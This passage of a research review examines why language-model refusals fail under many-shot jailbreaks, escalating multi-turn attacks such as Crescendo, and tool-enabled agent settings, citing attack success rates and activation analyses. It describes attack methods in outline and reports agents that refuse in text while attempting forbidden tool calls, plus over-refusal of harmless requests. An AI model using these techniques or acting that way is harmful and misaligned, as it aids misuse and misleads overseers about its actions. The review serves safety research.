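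Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, treat the model as if it were weighing hypotheses about what kind of text it is continuing. In a simplified version with two hypotheses, a complying assistant and a refusing one, Bayes' theorem gives

odds of compliance after n examples = (ρ_c / ρ_r) × (p_c / p_r)^n

where ρ_c and ρ_r are the prior probabilities of the two hypotheses, and p_c and p_r are the probabilities they assign to each example. As another illustration, let the prior odds be one to a million and let each example be twice as likely under compliance. Twenty examples then bring the odds to about even. If safety training made the prior odds a thousand times lower, ten more examples would cancel the improvement.

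Arora and colleagues fitted their full formula to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, which includes safety training. The tuned model had a lower prior on unsafe behavior, but enough examples still brought that behavior back. In small models trained on artificial data, more extensive fine-tuning suppressed unwanted behavior, though larger models needed more fine-tuning. Llama's tuning may therefore have failed because there was too little of it.

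Lowering the prior in the Bayesian formula adds a fixed number to the examples an attack needs, while raising C in the power law multiplies that number. The two formulas fit seven instruction-tuned models about equally well, so the fits don't establish how many more examples an attack needs after a given amount of safety training. Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

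In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded last-token activations for a fixed harmful request in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They placed these activations on a map computed from ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. In both models, the request lay among the harmful prompts when one harmful example came before it and among the harmless prompts when 16 did. With 2, 4 and 8 examples, it fell in order between those two positions.

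The drift seems to favor a state-bound rule, under which signs of harm fade along with refusals, but it could also reflect a weaker tendency to refuse while the model still recognized the harm elsewhere. The map can't easily distinguish the two because the harmful prompts that defined it are also prompts that models normally refuse. The second reading would be consistent with Zhao and colleagues' separation of the harm and refusal signals.

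Chen and colleagues interpret the drift as temporary fine-tuning. In their approximation, reading N harmful examples shifts the activations as a small training step on the same examples would:

ΔZ ≈ −(η/N) Σ ∇Z·∇Lᵢ

Z stands for the activations, η for the step size and Lᵢ for the training loss on example i. The formula describes the direction of the shift, but it averages over the N examples, so it doesn't by itself explain why the shift grows with N.

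### Length, behavior and imitated roles

Anil and colleagues sent the whole run of examples as a single query. The model was actually at turn 1 with an empty history, but the text resembled a conversation with hundreds of turns. Ye and colleagues therefore class many-shot prompts as user text that imitates the assistant's history. Such a prompt is longer than a bare request, demonstrates compliance and imitates the assistant's role, so the basic result can't show which of these differences weakens refusal.

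Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tried to separate the effect of a prompt's length from the effect of the behavior shown in its examples. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful examples, harmless examples, ordinary prose or meaningless text, then asked one of 50 harmful questions. In the Llama models, harmless examples raised the attack success rate as much as harmful ones or more. Meaningless text often worked as well. When they fitted different numbers of examples into the same length, success depended mainly on the length.

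These tests included an instruction that encouraged harmful answers. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. The results may therefore show that long prompts make models more susceptible to a malicious instruction, rather than that models learn compliance from examples. As prompts grew longer, attack success peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the limit.

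Length alone can't explain the results for Claude 2.0 either. When Anil and colleagues filled a long prompt with examples from only the discrimination category, the model did not become more willing to help with deception. Examples from every category except deception increased its willingness about as much as examples of deception itself. The model seems to have generalized from varied demonstrations of compliance.

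Ackerman and Panickssery gave Llama-3.1-8B harmful examples either in the model's real role tags or in made-up tags, which an attacker might use if the application removed the real ones. With real tags, the model receives the same tokens as in a genuine conversation. After 48 examples from one harmful set, about 45% of its replies were inappropriate with real tags and 1% with made-up ones. When the examples showed an assistant insulting the user, the shares were about 96% with real tags and 54% to 73% with made-up ones, depending on the judge.

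Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that this small model had trouble following unfamiliar tags, and results from Claude 2.0 support this. When Anil and colleagues swapped, translated or replaced its tags, the slope hardly changed and the attack seemed to become more effective. They also measured activations at unrelated words that stood in for the tags. Over the first few exchanges, these activations came to resemble those at the real user and assistant tags, so the model had inferred from the pattern which speaker each word marked.

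### Fine-tuning on many-shot prompts

Ackerman and Panickssery did flatten the curve by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 training examples, which included ordinary conversations and many-shot prompts that ended in an appropriate reply. The harmful prompts contained 8 to 49 shots and the insult prompts 8 to 65, half with real role tags and half with made-up ones. On the insult prompts with real tags, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001, so additional shots no longer made insults more likely. On one set of harmful prompts with made-up tags, the slope only went from −0.022 to −0.013.

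The share of appropriate replies after 48 insulting examples also rose, from about 4% to at least 97%. The model refused harmless requests less often and could still learn a number task from examples. In long ordinary conversations, though, two language-model judges preferred the original model's replies.

This contradicts the finding that targeted training changes only the intercept. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to the made-up tags in their training data, and report that without these tags the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set. The range of lengths may matter too. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 examples and tested on up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery tested on no more than 48, which was within their training range. Their flat line shows that training can change how a model responds to history in the situations the training covers.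 Their 8,192-token limit kept them from testing 500 examples, so they don't show whether the line stays flat at that length.

### The effect in newer models

Newer models are more resistant, but the effect hasn't disappeared. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of examples from 32 to 256, the attack success rate rose to 10.7% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3. For Qwen2.5-7B it rose from 22.0% to 39.5%, while Llama-3.1-8B peaked at 63.5% with 64 examples. The study's main table lists the 39.5% and 63.5% figures as 32-example results, so the exact numbers need some caution. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, and the strongest current models may behave differently.

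In some newer open models, compliance also doesn't rise steadily with more examples. *PANDAS* (2025) suggests that their safety training may have covered many-shot prompts of particular lengths, which would produce an uneven curve.

Chen and colleagues also compared two methods of fine-tuning on multi-turn safety data. On the harmful requests in HarmBench, the methods cut the success rate of many-shot attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 63.5% to 28.0% with one and 25.0% with the other. The more effective method also raised the rate of wrong refusals on XSTest from 9.0% to 28.0%.

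Adding one example of a refused request to the prompt worked better than either. The rate fell to 4.2% when the refusal came after the final request, but only to 42.5% when it came in the middle of the harmful examples and to 58.0% when it came at the start. The frequency of wrong refusals hardly changed. One refusal close to the answer was enough to make the model refuse again, so the harmful examples had evidently not erased its ability to do so. Li and colleagues also observed that explicit refusals in earlier turns of a real conversation make later refusals more likely.

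## Do escalating conversations change the model's state, or only add attempts and content?

A many-shot prompt imitates a long conversation within a single message. In a real conversation, the model writes its own replies and the user can react to them. Crescendo, an attack that Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced in 2024, exploits this. It starts with questions that seem harmless, refers back to the model's answers, and gradually approaches a request that the model would refuse if it came first (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025, *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*).

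Bullwinkel and colleagues ran 20 automated Crescendo conversations for each of ten harmful requests. The attack succeeded 64.2% of the time against Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 54.2% of the time against a version with circuit breakers, a kind of extra training that disrupts the model's internal representations of harmful content. The technique's developers had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for a range of single-turn attacks, so the protection did not seem to carry over to conversations.

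If the growing history weakens refusal, these results show that dialogue state matters. But each Crescendo conversation could run for ten turns and go back ten times to replace a message, while a direct request gets only one attempt.

### What a conversation adds besides history

Extra attempts alone can make a large difference. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

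1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) reports that its automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 35% of requests in one turn and 86% within five. Five independent attempts at 35% would succeed 88% of the time, so extra attempts alone could explain the gain. History could still contribute because, as in the past-tense experiments, some requests may resist repeated attempts much more than others, and five attempts without history might then have succeeded on fewer than 86% of requests.

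The content also changes, because the earlier messages supply background that a direct request leaves out. The attacker learns from each reply what the model accepts, which helps them ask a better next question even if the earlier exchanges have no effect on the model.

### Editing the history before a fixed question

Li and colleagues took conversations from their own multi-turn attack, kept the final question the same and edited the text before it. They made three kinds of changes:

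- They put the earlier passages in random order, three times for each conversation, and averaged the scores.
- They shortened the history, either by cutting each passage to 30% or 50% of its length or by keeping only the last one or two passages.
- They inserted a refusal at the beginning, in the middle or at the end, or replaced the first passage with one.

All three reduced compliance. An inserted refusal had the most effect when it came late in the history or replaced the first passage. The late-refusal result matches Chen and colleagues' many-shot results, in which a refusal close to the answer gave the most protection. But keeping the last two passages led to less compliance than keeping only the last one, so a longer history did not always increase compliance.

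The final question was the same each time, so the answers must have depended on the text before it. But this doesn't show that the number of turns mattered. Reordering the passages may have stopped them from explaining the final question, and shortening them removed facts, so these edits changed the content too. The attack also placed the earlier passages inside the prompt as text, much as a many-shot prompt does. The inserted refusals are the clearest evidence that history had an effect, because they left the other passages intact.

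Li and colleagues also removed parts of the attack one at a time and tested each version on Llama-3-8B with 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The full attack succeeded on 94.0% of the requests. Removing the history lowered the success rate by 25.5%, and removing the retries lowered it by 19.7%. They don't specify whether these are percentage points or percentages of the original rate, but the difference is small. The attack still succeeded on 68.5% or 70.0% of requests without history, and on 74.3% or 75.5% without retries, respectively.

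About seven in ten requests therefore succeeded as repeated single-turn queries, so wording, framing and repeated attempts were enough for most of the attack's success. Removing the wording and framing also lowered the success rate. The figure for retries is harder to interpret, because removing them both reduced the number of attempts and left refusals in the history for the model to imitate.

The attack also adapted its questions to the model's replies. The full attack's success rates on HarmBench ranged from 74.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the models tested are old.

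In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) used newer models and separated the effect of conversation history more cleanly from the effect of repeated attempts. Nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each received the same 60 final requests after different histories, with ten trials for each combination of request and history. Jordan scored only the answer to the final request.

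When the conversation began with a harmless factual question on the same topic, compliance with the final request fell in all nine models, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points. For Claude Opus 5 it fell from 29.3% to 10.8%. If refusal were strongest at turn 1, we would expect compliance to rise instead.

The effect of an earlier refusal depended on the model. Opus 5 and three other Anthropic models became more compliant after refusing a larger version of the same request. Opus 5 then complied with the smaller request 65.8% of the time. But compliance fell from 58.8% to 43.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 24.7% to 1.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 29.8% to 13.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. So a refusal in the history doesn't always make the next refusal more likely, although Li and colleagues' results might suggest it does.

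These 60 requests asked for negative opinions about kinds of institutions, such as which one deserved a particular accusation. They were not harmful by the standards of safety benchmarks. On public benchmark requests that the models sometimes refused, no model complied significantly more often after an earlier refusal, and Opus 5's compliance rate fell by 13.3 points. The experiment shows that conversation history can change whether a model refuses, even when the final request and the number of answers stay the same. It gives little reason to think that ordinary earlier turns make harmful requests succeed more often.

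A model that ignored the history would also be unsafe, because earlier messages can contain the facts that make an action dangerous. *DailySafe* (2026) tested whether models use such facts. In one of its 60 cases, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 meters, and an earlier message gives the vehicle's height as either 2.26 or 2.00 meters. The final request, the images and the assistant's earlier replies are the same in both versions.

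GPT-6 Sol went along with the plan in 17.2% of trials when the risk was present and 85.0% when the edited message removed it. The rates were 3.3% and 73.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 6.7% and 71.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These current models take the content of earlier turns into account. The cases involve everyday dangers and users who aren't trying to deceive the model, so they don't measure resistance to escalation.

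### Signs of harm and refusal during a conversation

Li and colleagues measured how strongly Llama-3-8B's activations pointed along the refusal direction. At the final layer, the value was 2.35 for a direct harmful request. During their attack, it was 0.13 after the first turn, 0.08 after the second and −0.008 after the third. Most of the drop had therefore happened by the end of the first turn, whereas we would expect a gradual decline if the growing history gradually wore refusal down.

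About 94% of the fall had thus occurred by the end of the first turn, when there was almost no history. The attack's first message differed from the direct request in wording and framing, and these differences could explain the drop without any effect from earlier turns. Li and colleagues describe one large step out of the refusal region, followed by small steps.

An attack can also succeed without bringing the refusal signal close to zero. Two other multi-turn attacks left the signal clearly positive but still succeeded on 85.5% and 79.0% of the HarmBench requests against the same model, so the signal's size is a poor guide to how often different attacks succeed.

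Bullwinkel and colleagues looked for signs of harm in the answer instead. For five successful Crescendo conversations, they kept the final harmful answer fixed and varied how many of the preceding exchanges the model read. A classifier trained on ordinary single-turn exchanges used the model's activations to label each token of the answer as harmful or harmless. The classifier was more than 99% accurate on new single-turn examples.

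The classifier labeled a smaller share of the answer's tokens as harmful when more of the conversation came before the answer. In most conversations, the share dropped sharply when the model read two exchanges instead of one. The share rose when a direct harmful request replaced the whole conversation. The answer was the same each time, so these differences came from the text before it.

This looks like a rule tied to the dialogue state. But the classifier was trained only on single-turn examples, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that its results may reflect some other difference between those examples and conversations. The classifier could have missed harm that the model represented differently in a longer context.

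*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* points toward this second explanation. It used Crescendo and two other attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and measured activations at the end of the user's message. The harm directions that came from multi-turn conversations separated harmful from harmless conversations better at later turns, and best when the model had the full history. The harm directions were only weakly related to the directions that separated successful attacks from failed ones.

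On this evidence, the models recognized harm better as the conversation went on but did not reliably refuse. That fits recognition without refusal better than a state-bound rule. Part of the trend may simply reflect that later messages in an attack usually state the harmful aim more openly. The study also didn't test whether changing the activations would change the answers, so it can't show what caused the models to comply.

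The two studies measured different things, and both could be right. A detector trained on single messages can fail in long conversations even when the model's activations contain enough information to recognize the harm. The way the model represents harm therefore seems to depend on dialogue state. Whatever part of the model triggers refusal may miss the new form just as the detector does, though neither study tests this.

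Harmless history alone seems to have a much smaller effect on the internal signals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) placed one harmless question on the same topic, and the model's answer, before each harmful request. A detector based on a refusal-related signal flagged 93.0% of the requests without this exchange and 89.5% with it. This suggests that reaching a second turn has little effect by itself, although one exchange is a short history.

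### The same content in one message

Putting a whole conversation into one message keeps most of its content but removes the separate turns. Bullwinkel and colleagues did this with their five conversations, including the model's earlier replies. The models generally still gave harmful answers, and the share of answer tokens that looked harmful was nearly the same as in the original conversations, so the role tags around the earlier replies made almost no difference.

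Blocking the model from drawing on its earlier replies when it processed the final answer made more of the answer look harmful in some conversations, which suggests that the replies had helped make it seem harmless. In other conversations, this had little effect, and the user's messages probably mattered more.

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in *One-Shot is Enough*. They took 537 conversations in which human testers had successfully attacked language models and combined the user's messages from each into one, leaving out the model's replies. Across four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, the single messages succeeded between 70.6% and 95.9% of the time. Their success rate was up to 17.5 percentage points higher than that of the original conversations.

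This comparison gave the single messages an advantage. Ha and colleagues combined each conversation into one message in three ways and based the overall score on the most harmful of the three replies, while the original conversation produced only one. Three attempts would have raised the single messages' score even if they were no more effective. The new formats also changed the surface content, and Ha and colleagues believe the formats helped the requests get past the models' safeguards. The result shows that many attacks still work without separate turns or replies from the model, but it doesn't show that one message is more dangerous than a conversation.

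Another approach is to keep the turns but remove the earliest ones. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, took successful conversations and sent only the last k messages in a new conversation, where the model wrote new replies. They defined the effective horizon as the smallest k that gives nearly the original result:

H = min { k : ṽₖ ≥ v − ε }

Here v is the harmfulness score of the original conversation, ṽₖ is the score with only the last k messages, and ε is a small allowed difference.

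In two-turn conversations, the effective horizon averaged 73% of the original length for one attack and 68% for another. The horizon in these conversations can only be one or two messages, so the final message alone must have been enough in about 54% of conversations for the first attack and 64% for the second. In 111 successful five-turn conversations, the horizon averaged 51% of the original length, or about two and a half messages.

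Earlier messages were thus often unnecessary once the attacker had found the later ones, though Wei and colleagues point out that the earlier messages may have helped the attacker find them. The method probably underestimates the horizons somewhat, because it counts the smallest value of k that works, and each value tried gives the attack another chance to succeed by luck. Still, the average horizon in longer conversations was more than one message, so many of these attacks seemed to need some history.

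Some attacks labeled "multi-turn" usually succeed on the first turn. *PsychJail* (2026) allowed five turns against each of four models, but successful attacks took a median of one turn and a mean of between 1.20 and 1.37, so most of them could not have depended on an earlier exchange.

### How much the extra attempts explain

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of budget, judge and attack design in *MT-JailBench*. They tested five multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests, first with the original studies' settings and up to 50 messages to the model. They then limited every attack to ten messages, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Finally, they counted a success only if three different judges agreed. The table gives the results for GPT-5, a 2025 model.

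| Attack | Original settings | Limited budget | Limited budget, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack had the highest success rate under its original settings, but its rate fell to less than half of X-Teaming's when both had the same budget and judges. Across four models, the smaller budget lowered success rates by up to 35.9 percentage points. The choice of judge mattered even more for some attacks. Most of Foot-in-the-Door's apparent successes no longer counted when all three judges had to agree.

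Crescendo's success rate changed little with the budget, by between −3.2 and +5.0 points across the four models. This is some evidence against the idea that multi-turn attacks succeed only because they make more attempts. But a ten-message attack still sends more messages than a single-turn attack, and Zhang and colleagues compared multi-turn attacks only with one another. They did not include a single-turn attack with the same budget, so their results don't show how well Crescendo would do without the conversation history.

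In experiments that swapped parts between attacks, the method of writing messages accounted for most of the variation in success. The two most successful attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, both write each message in response to the conversation so far. Their success could mean that a well-chosen history weakens refusal, or that the model's replies help the attacker write a better question. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

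Repeating the same conversation can also raise an attack's success rate. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 10,389 scripted attacks of two to six turns. Because the user's messages are fixed, repeating a conversation adds attempts without letting the attacker adapt. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the attacks succeeded against Qwen3-8B 48.0% of the time on one try and 86.1% within ten tries. For GPT-4.1-mini, the rate rose from 80.4% to 93.2%.

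Average success rates can also hide large differences between kinds of attack. In a test of AI agents that authorize payments, *APort Vault* (2026) found that attacks relying on forged receipts succeeded once in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 times in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. The other six categories of attack together succeeded 9 times in 36,020 single-turn attempts and 18 times in 34,253 multi-turn attempts, so nearly all of the multi-turn advantage came from one technique. The test covers only one kind of task, but it shows why an overall advantage for multi-turn attacks may be weak evidence about conversations in general.

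### Comparisons with equal budgets

Song and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that additional turns have an effect. They compared multi-turn conversations with single-turn attacks that had the same harmful aims, and measured success on the first try. The conversations succeeded more often, and the difference grew with the number of turns. In the five categories where single-turn attacks did worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8%.

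Single-turn and multi-turn attacks got the same number of tries in the test, but they were selected differently beforehand. Song and colleagues kept conversations that had already succeeded against several models, and repeatedly trained their attack generator on the successful ones. A different system wrote the single-turn attacks. Focusing on the five categories with the lowest single-turn success rates also exaggerates the difference, because some of those rates were probably low by chance. The larger advantage of six-turn conversations may therefore come from better-selected attacks with more content, as well as from the longer history.

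*David vs. Goliath* (2026) used the same reinforcement learning method to train a model to attack an AI agent in two settings, either with one message and a larger allowance of text or with up to three turns. On the hardest tasks, the highest success rate during training was 73.1% with one message and 77.4% with several turns. Even with the larger allowance, the single-message attacker ended up using short messages of about 70 tokens. The 4.3-point difference is small and comes from one comparison, so it may partly be chance.

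Researchers can also use equal budgets to test whether a longer history helps an attack already under way. Wei and colleagues ran X-Teaming for five turns and gave the failed attempts five more. Some continued with their full history, while others went back to their most successful point and kept only the messages needed to reproduce it. The table shows the success rates on 159 harmful requests, including for several models from 2026.

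| Model | After five turns | Five more turns, full history | Five more turns, shortened history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 90.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.9% | 81.1% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 54.7% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 34.0% | 42.8% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 15.1% | 18.2% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 22.0% | 33.9% |

Shortening the conversation history raised success rates for every model. Part of the gain came from dropping the unsuccessful turns after the best point. When Wei and colleagues returned to that point but kept all the earlier messages, success rates rose by an average of 10.5 points, compared with 17.4 points for the shortened history. The older messages seem to have made the models more resistant, perhaps because they contained refusals or made the harmful aim easier to notice. However, finding the shorter history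 requires additional replays, which may have given that version more chances to succeed.

The newer models generally resisted better, but they varied widely. ActorBreaker's success rate after five turns ranged from 8.2% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 37.1% on Qwen3-30B-A3B. These results don't cover the most capable current models from OpenAI and Google, or any from Anthropic, and commercial services may also have filters outside the model.

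When the number of attempts is held equal, the evidence suggests that conversation history affects refusal, but not that refusal generally weakens as turns accumulate. Harmless earlier questions and older messages from failed attacks seem to make models more cautious, while a history written to lead up to a harmful request can make them less cautious. Much of this loss of caution appears to come from the content of the history, since it often persists when the same text is sent in one message. The large gaps between single-turn and multi-turn attack success rates in many studies also reflect extra attempts, lenient judges and better-adapted questions, so they overstate how much the dialogue state matters.

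A more decisive experiment would present the same harmful content both as separate turns and as one message, sampling each equally often. It would also test the direct request after a harmless history of the same length. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* used conditions close to these, and found that combining the turns into one message generally made harmful conversations harder to tell from harmless ones by the model's activations. Separate turns may therefore affect how clearly a model represents harm, but the study did not compare refusal rates across these conditions.

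## Does refusal learned in chat hold once tools are available?

Unlike a longer history, a tool lets a model's answer cause actions outside the conversation. A developer makes a tool available by adding its name, purpose and required inputs to the prompt. The model can then write a call in a fixed format, and software outside the model carries it out. For example, a call to send an email names the email function and gives a recipient and a message. A model can refuse in chat by writing a refusal, but when it has tools it also has to avoid writing the harmful call.

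If safety training had taught models a general rule, a list of tools in the prompt should make little difference to whether they refuse. Rodríguez and colleagues tested this by moving from chat to tool use in steps. The harmful requests from AgentHarm kept their original wording throughout. Only the system message, the list of tools and a closing sentence about how to respond changed:

- In the *conversation* condition, the system message described a helpful assistant, and the closing sentence asked for an answer in prose.
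- *Agentic framing* replaced the system message with one about an autonomous assistant that should act through its tools, but the prompt listed no tools.
- *Tool exposure* added seven general tools, such as email and money transfer, and the functions that the request called for. The closing sentence still asked for prose. One version kept the system message's instruction to call tools, and another removed it.
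- The *instruction to act* combined the agentic system message and the tools with a closing sentence that told the model to carry out the request.

The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model refused in its first reply, before any tool had returned a result.

| Model | Conversation | Agentic framing | Tool exposure, no instruction to call | Tool exposure, system message says to call | Instruction to act |
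|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
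| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

Refusal rates fell in all eight models between the conversation and the instruction to act, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Agentic framing had little effect and sometimes raised refusal slightly. Exposing tools without an instruction to call them accounted for 23% to 62% of the final drop. That share was 35% to 88% when the system message also told the model to use its tools.

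Refusal rates in chat were a poor predictor of refusal rates with tools. In chat, Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1% of the time and Gemma-4-12B refused 93.5%. When told to act, Llama refused 9.6% of the time and Gemma refused 78.0%.

### How much of the drop comes from the tools?

Agentic framing and the second version of tool exposure had the same system message, so the list of tools was the main difference between their prompts. Adding the list lowered refusal by 9.0 points for Gemma-4-12B and 56.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B, with the other models in between.

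The measure of refusal also changed at this step. Without tools, a language model judged the text of each answer. With tools, Rodríguez and colleagues checked whether the tested model had called a function that would carry out the request. This probably makes the drop look smaller than it was, because a model that wrote out harmful help in prose, as the prompt asked, would not have made a call. The measure stayed the same for the last step, from tool exposure to the instruction to act. For Qwen3-32B, that step alone lowered refusal from 73.0% to 29.5%.

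Part of the difference in refusal rates may be excessive caution in chat that disappears when the models have tools. Without tools, the models also refused between 23% and 61% of the study's harmless requests, not counting answers that only cited a lack of tools. The breakdown of refusals covers only the conditions without tools, so it doesn't show whether tools also made the models refuse fewer harmless requests. Excessive caution in chat would not make the models any safer with tools, since Llama-3.1-8B still attempted about nine in ten of the harmful tasks.

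A smaller experiment used requests that were harmful only because of their context. In 250 scenarios, the user asked the assistant to send someone's private information to a person who was not entitled to it. The system message forbade such disclosures and was identical whether or not the assistant was instructed to act. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.6% of these requests when asked for prose and 0.4% when told to use the tool. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate fell from 86.4% to zero. The rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 34.0% to 29.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

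### Can the model still tell that a request is harmful?

The models might refuse less because tools keep them from recognizing harm. To check, Rodríguez and colleagues computed one harm direction from conversations and another from prompts with tools, using the difference of averages described earlier for the refusal direction. A request's harm score is how far its activations point along such a direction. The researchers measured how well the scores separated harmful from harmless requests with a statistic called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve:

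AUROC = P(score of a random harmful request > score of a random harmless request)

The earlier figures of 76% to 91% for the conversation direction on prompts with tools use this statistic. The direction from tool prompts did about as well on conversations, at 73% to 94%, so each direction transferred fairly well to the other setting.

However, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose that harmful requests score 5 and harmless ones 3 in chat, and that tools lower the scores to 3 and 1. The AUROC is 1 in both settings, but a model that refuses requests scoring above 4 would refuse the harmful ones only in chat. A similar shift occurred in the seven models other than gpt-oss-20b, where 81% to 100% of requests had a lower harm score with tools than without.

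Rodríguez and colleagues compared this shift with the shift along 400 random directions in each model. Relative to the usual spread of scores, scores along the harm direction shifted about as much as those along a typical random direction. Tools therefore seem to change a model's activations in general rather than specifically weaken its representation of harm. Refusal could still weaken, however, because a mechanism that relies on one fixed direction would receive a lower score no matter how much scores along other directions shifted.

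### The same harm score, but fewer refusals

A better test compares refusal at equal harm scores. In conversation, the models refused at a high rate almost regardless of the score. With tools, they rarely refused at low scores, and refusal rose abruptly at higher ones. Refusal rates in the two settings differed by 43 to 98 percentage points for the lowest-scoring third of harmful requests, and by less for the highest-scoring requests.

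A model's refusal threshold is the score at which it refuses half the time. This threshold was higher with tools than in conversation for all eight models. In conversation, five of the models had thresholds below the scores of all the harmful requests in the test. With tools, all eight had thresholds within the range of those scores, so they tended not to refuse the less obviously harmful requests.

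The differences among models also suggest that poorer recognition of harm was not the main reason refusals fell. If it were, we would expect the model with the larger loss of recognition to lose more refusals. Applying the conversation direction to tool prompts lowered its AUROC only slightly for Qwen3-32B, from 0.944 to 0.913, yet that model lost about 70% of its refusals. The AUROC fell more for Gemma-4-12B, from 0.911 to 0.825, but that model lost only about 17%.

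All of this supports the view that the models can recognize harm without refusing. But the harm and refusal directions lie so close together where the study measured them that the models may have been equally inclined to refuse in both settings, but less likely to act on that inclination with tools. Either way, refusal fails after the model has recognized the harm.

### Different neurons, similar information

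Recognition of harm still depended partly on the setting. The harm directions from the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.22 to 0.71, compared with at least 0.94 for two estimates from the same setting. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine near zero, so the harm directions overlapped but were far from the same.

Rodríguez and colleagues then looked at individual neurons, the small units whose outputs add up to a model's activations. In four late layers, they measured how much each neuron contributed to the harm signal in each setting, and ranked the neurons by

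qⱼ = |contribution of neuron j with tools| − |contribution of neuron j in conversation|

The neurons at the top of this ranking mattered more with tools, and those at the bottom mattered more in conversation. The researchers ablated each group by fixing its neurons at their average values for harmless requests, then measured the harm signal in the final layer.

In the seven dense models, which use their whole network for every token, ablating 800 or more of a setting's own neurons weakened that setting's harm signal more than ablating the other setting's neurons or a comparable random group. The pattern did not appear in gpt-oss-20b, which sends each token through only some parts of its network, and it was inconsistent when the researchers ablated attention heads instead.

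So the models seem to detect harm partly through different neurons in the two settings, which is some evidence for the state-bound rule. But the ablations measured only the harm signal, so they don't show that either group of neurons produces refusals.

Refusals with tools were also easier to break than refusals in conversation. For each model, the researchers took 8 to 12 requests it had refused in both settings and ran an automated search for a short string that would make it comply. Within 40 steps, the search broke between 83% and 100% of the refusals with tools in five models. In four of those five, it broke at most 25% of the refusals in conversation. In the two Gemma models, it broke 20% and 25% of the refusals with tools and none in conversation. The comparison is only approximate, because the samples are small and the search aimed for a tool call in the tool setting but a compliant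 opening phrase in conversation.

The study does not establish which stage of training causes the gap. Safety training may have included too few examples with tools, or tool-use training may have taught the models to call a function whenever a suitable one is available. Adding tool definitions to safety examples, even where the model has no use for them, might address the first problem, and changing the tool-use data might address the second. The models ran with their reasoning modes off where possible, so the results may not hold for models that reason before they act.

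### Refusing in words and making the call

Researchers had seen a similar gap in older commercial models. Kumar and colleagues reported in 2025 that a browser agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful tasks, although the model refused the same requests in chat (recounted in *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026). People had reworded the requests for the agent, so the figure seems to reflect the effects of both the browser and the wording.

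Cartagena and Teixeira examined whether a model can refuse and comply in the same interaction. They gave six commercial and open models, all released by early 2026, simulated tools for work in fields such as medicine, law and finance. The users asked for data that the assistant should not have accessed, sometimes with a known jailbreak technique. With harmless control requests included, the study collected 17,420 usable results. An interaction counted as a gap when both of these were true:

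- The model attempted at least one forbidden tool call.
- Its final message refused the request and contained none of the planted personal data.

Every model sometimes refused in its text but also attempted a forbidden tool call. This happened 219 times under a system message that stressed safety, or in about 5% of the interactions with harmful requests. The gap between text and tool calls was largest for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 under a system message that encouraged tool use. It refused in its final text 266 times, and in 211 of those cases (79.3%) it had also attempted a forbidden call. The corresponding figure for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7.2%.

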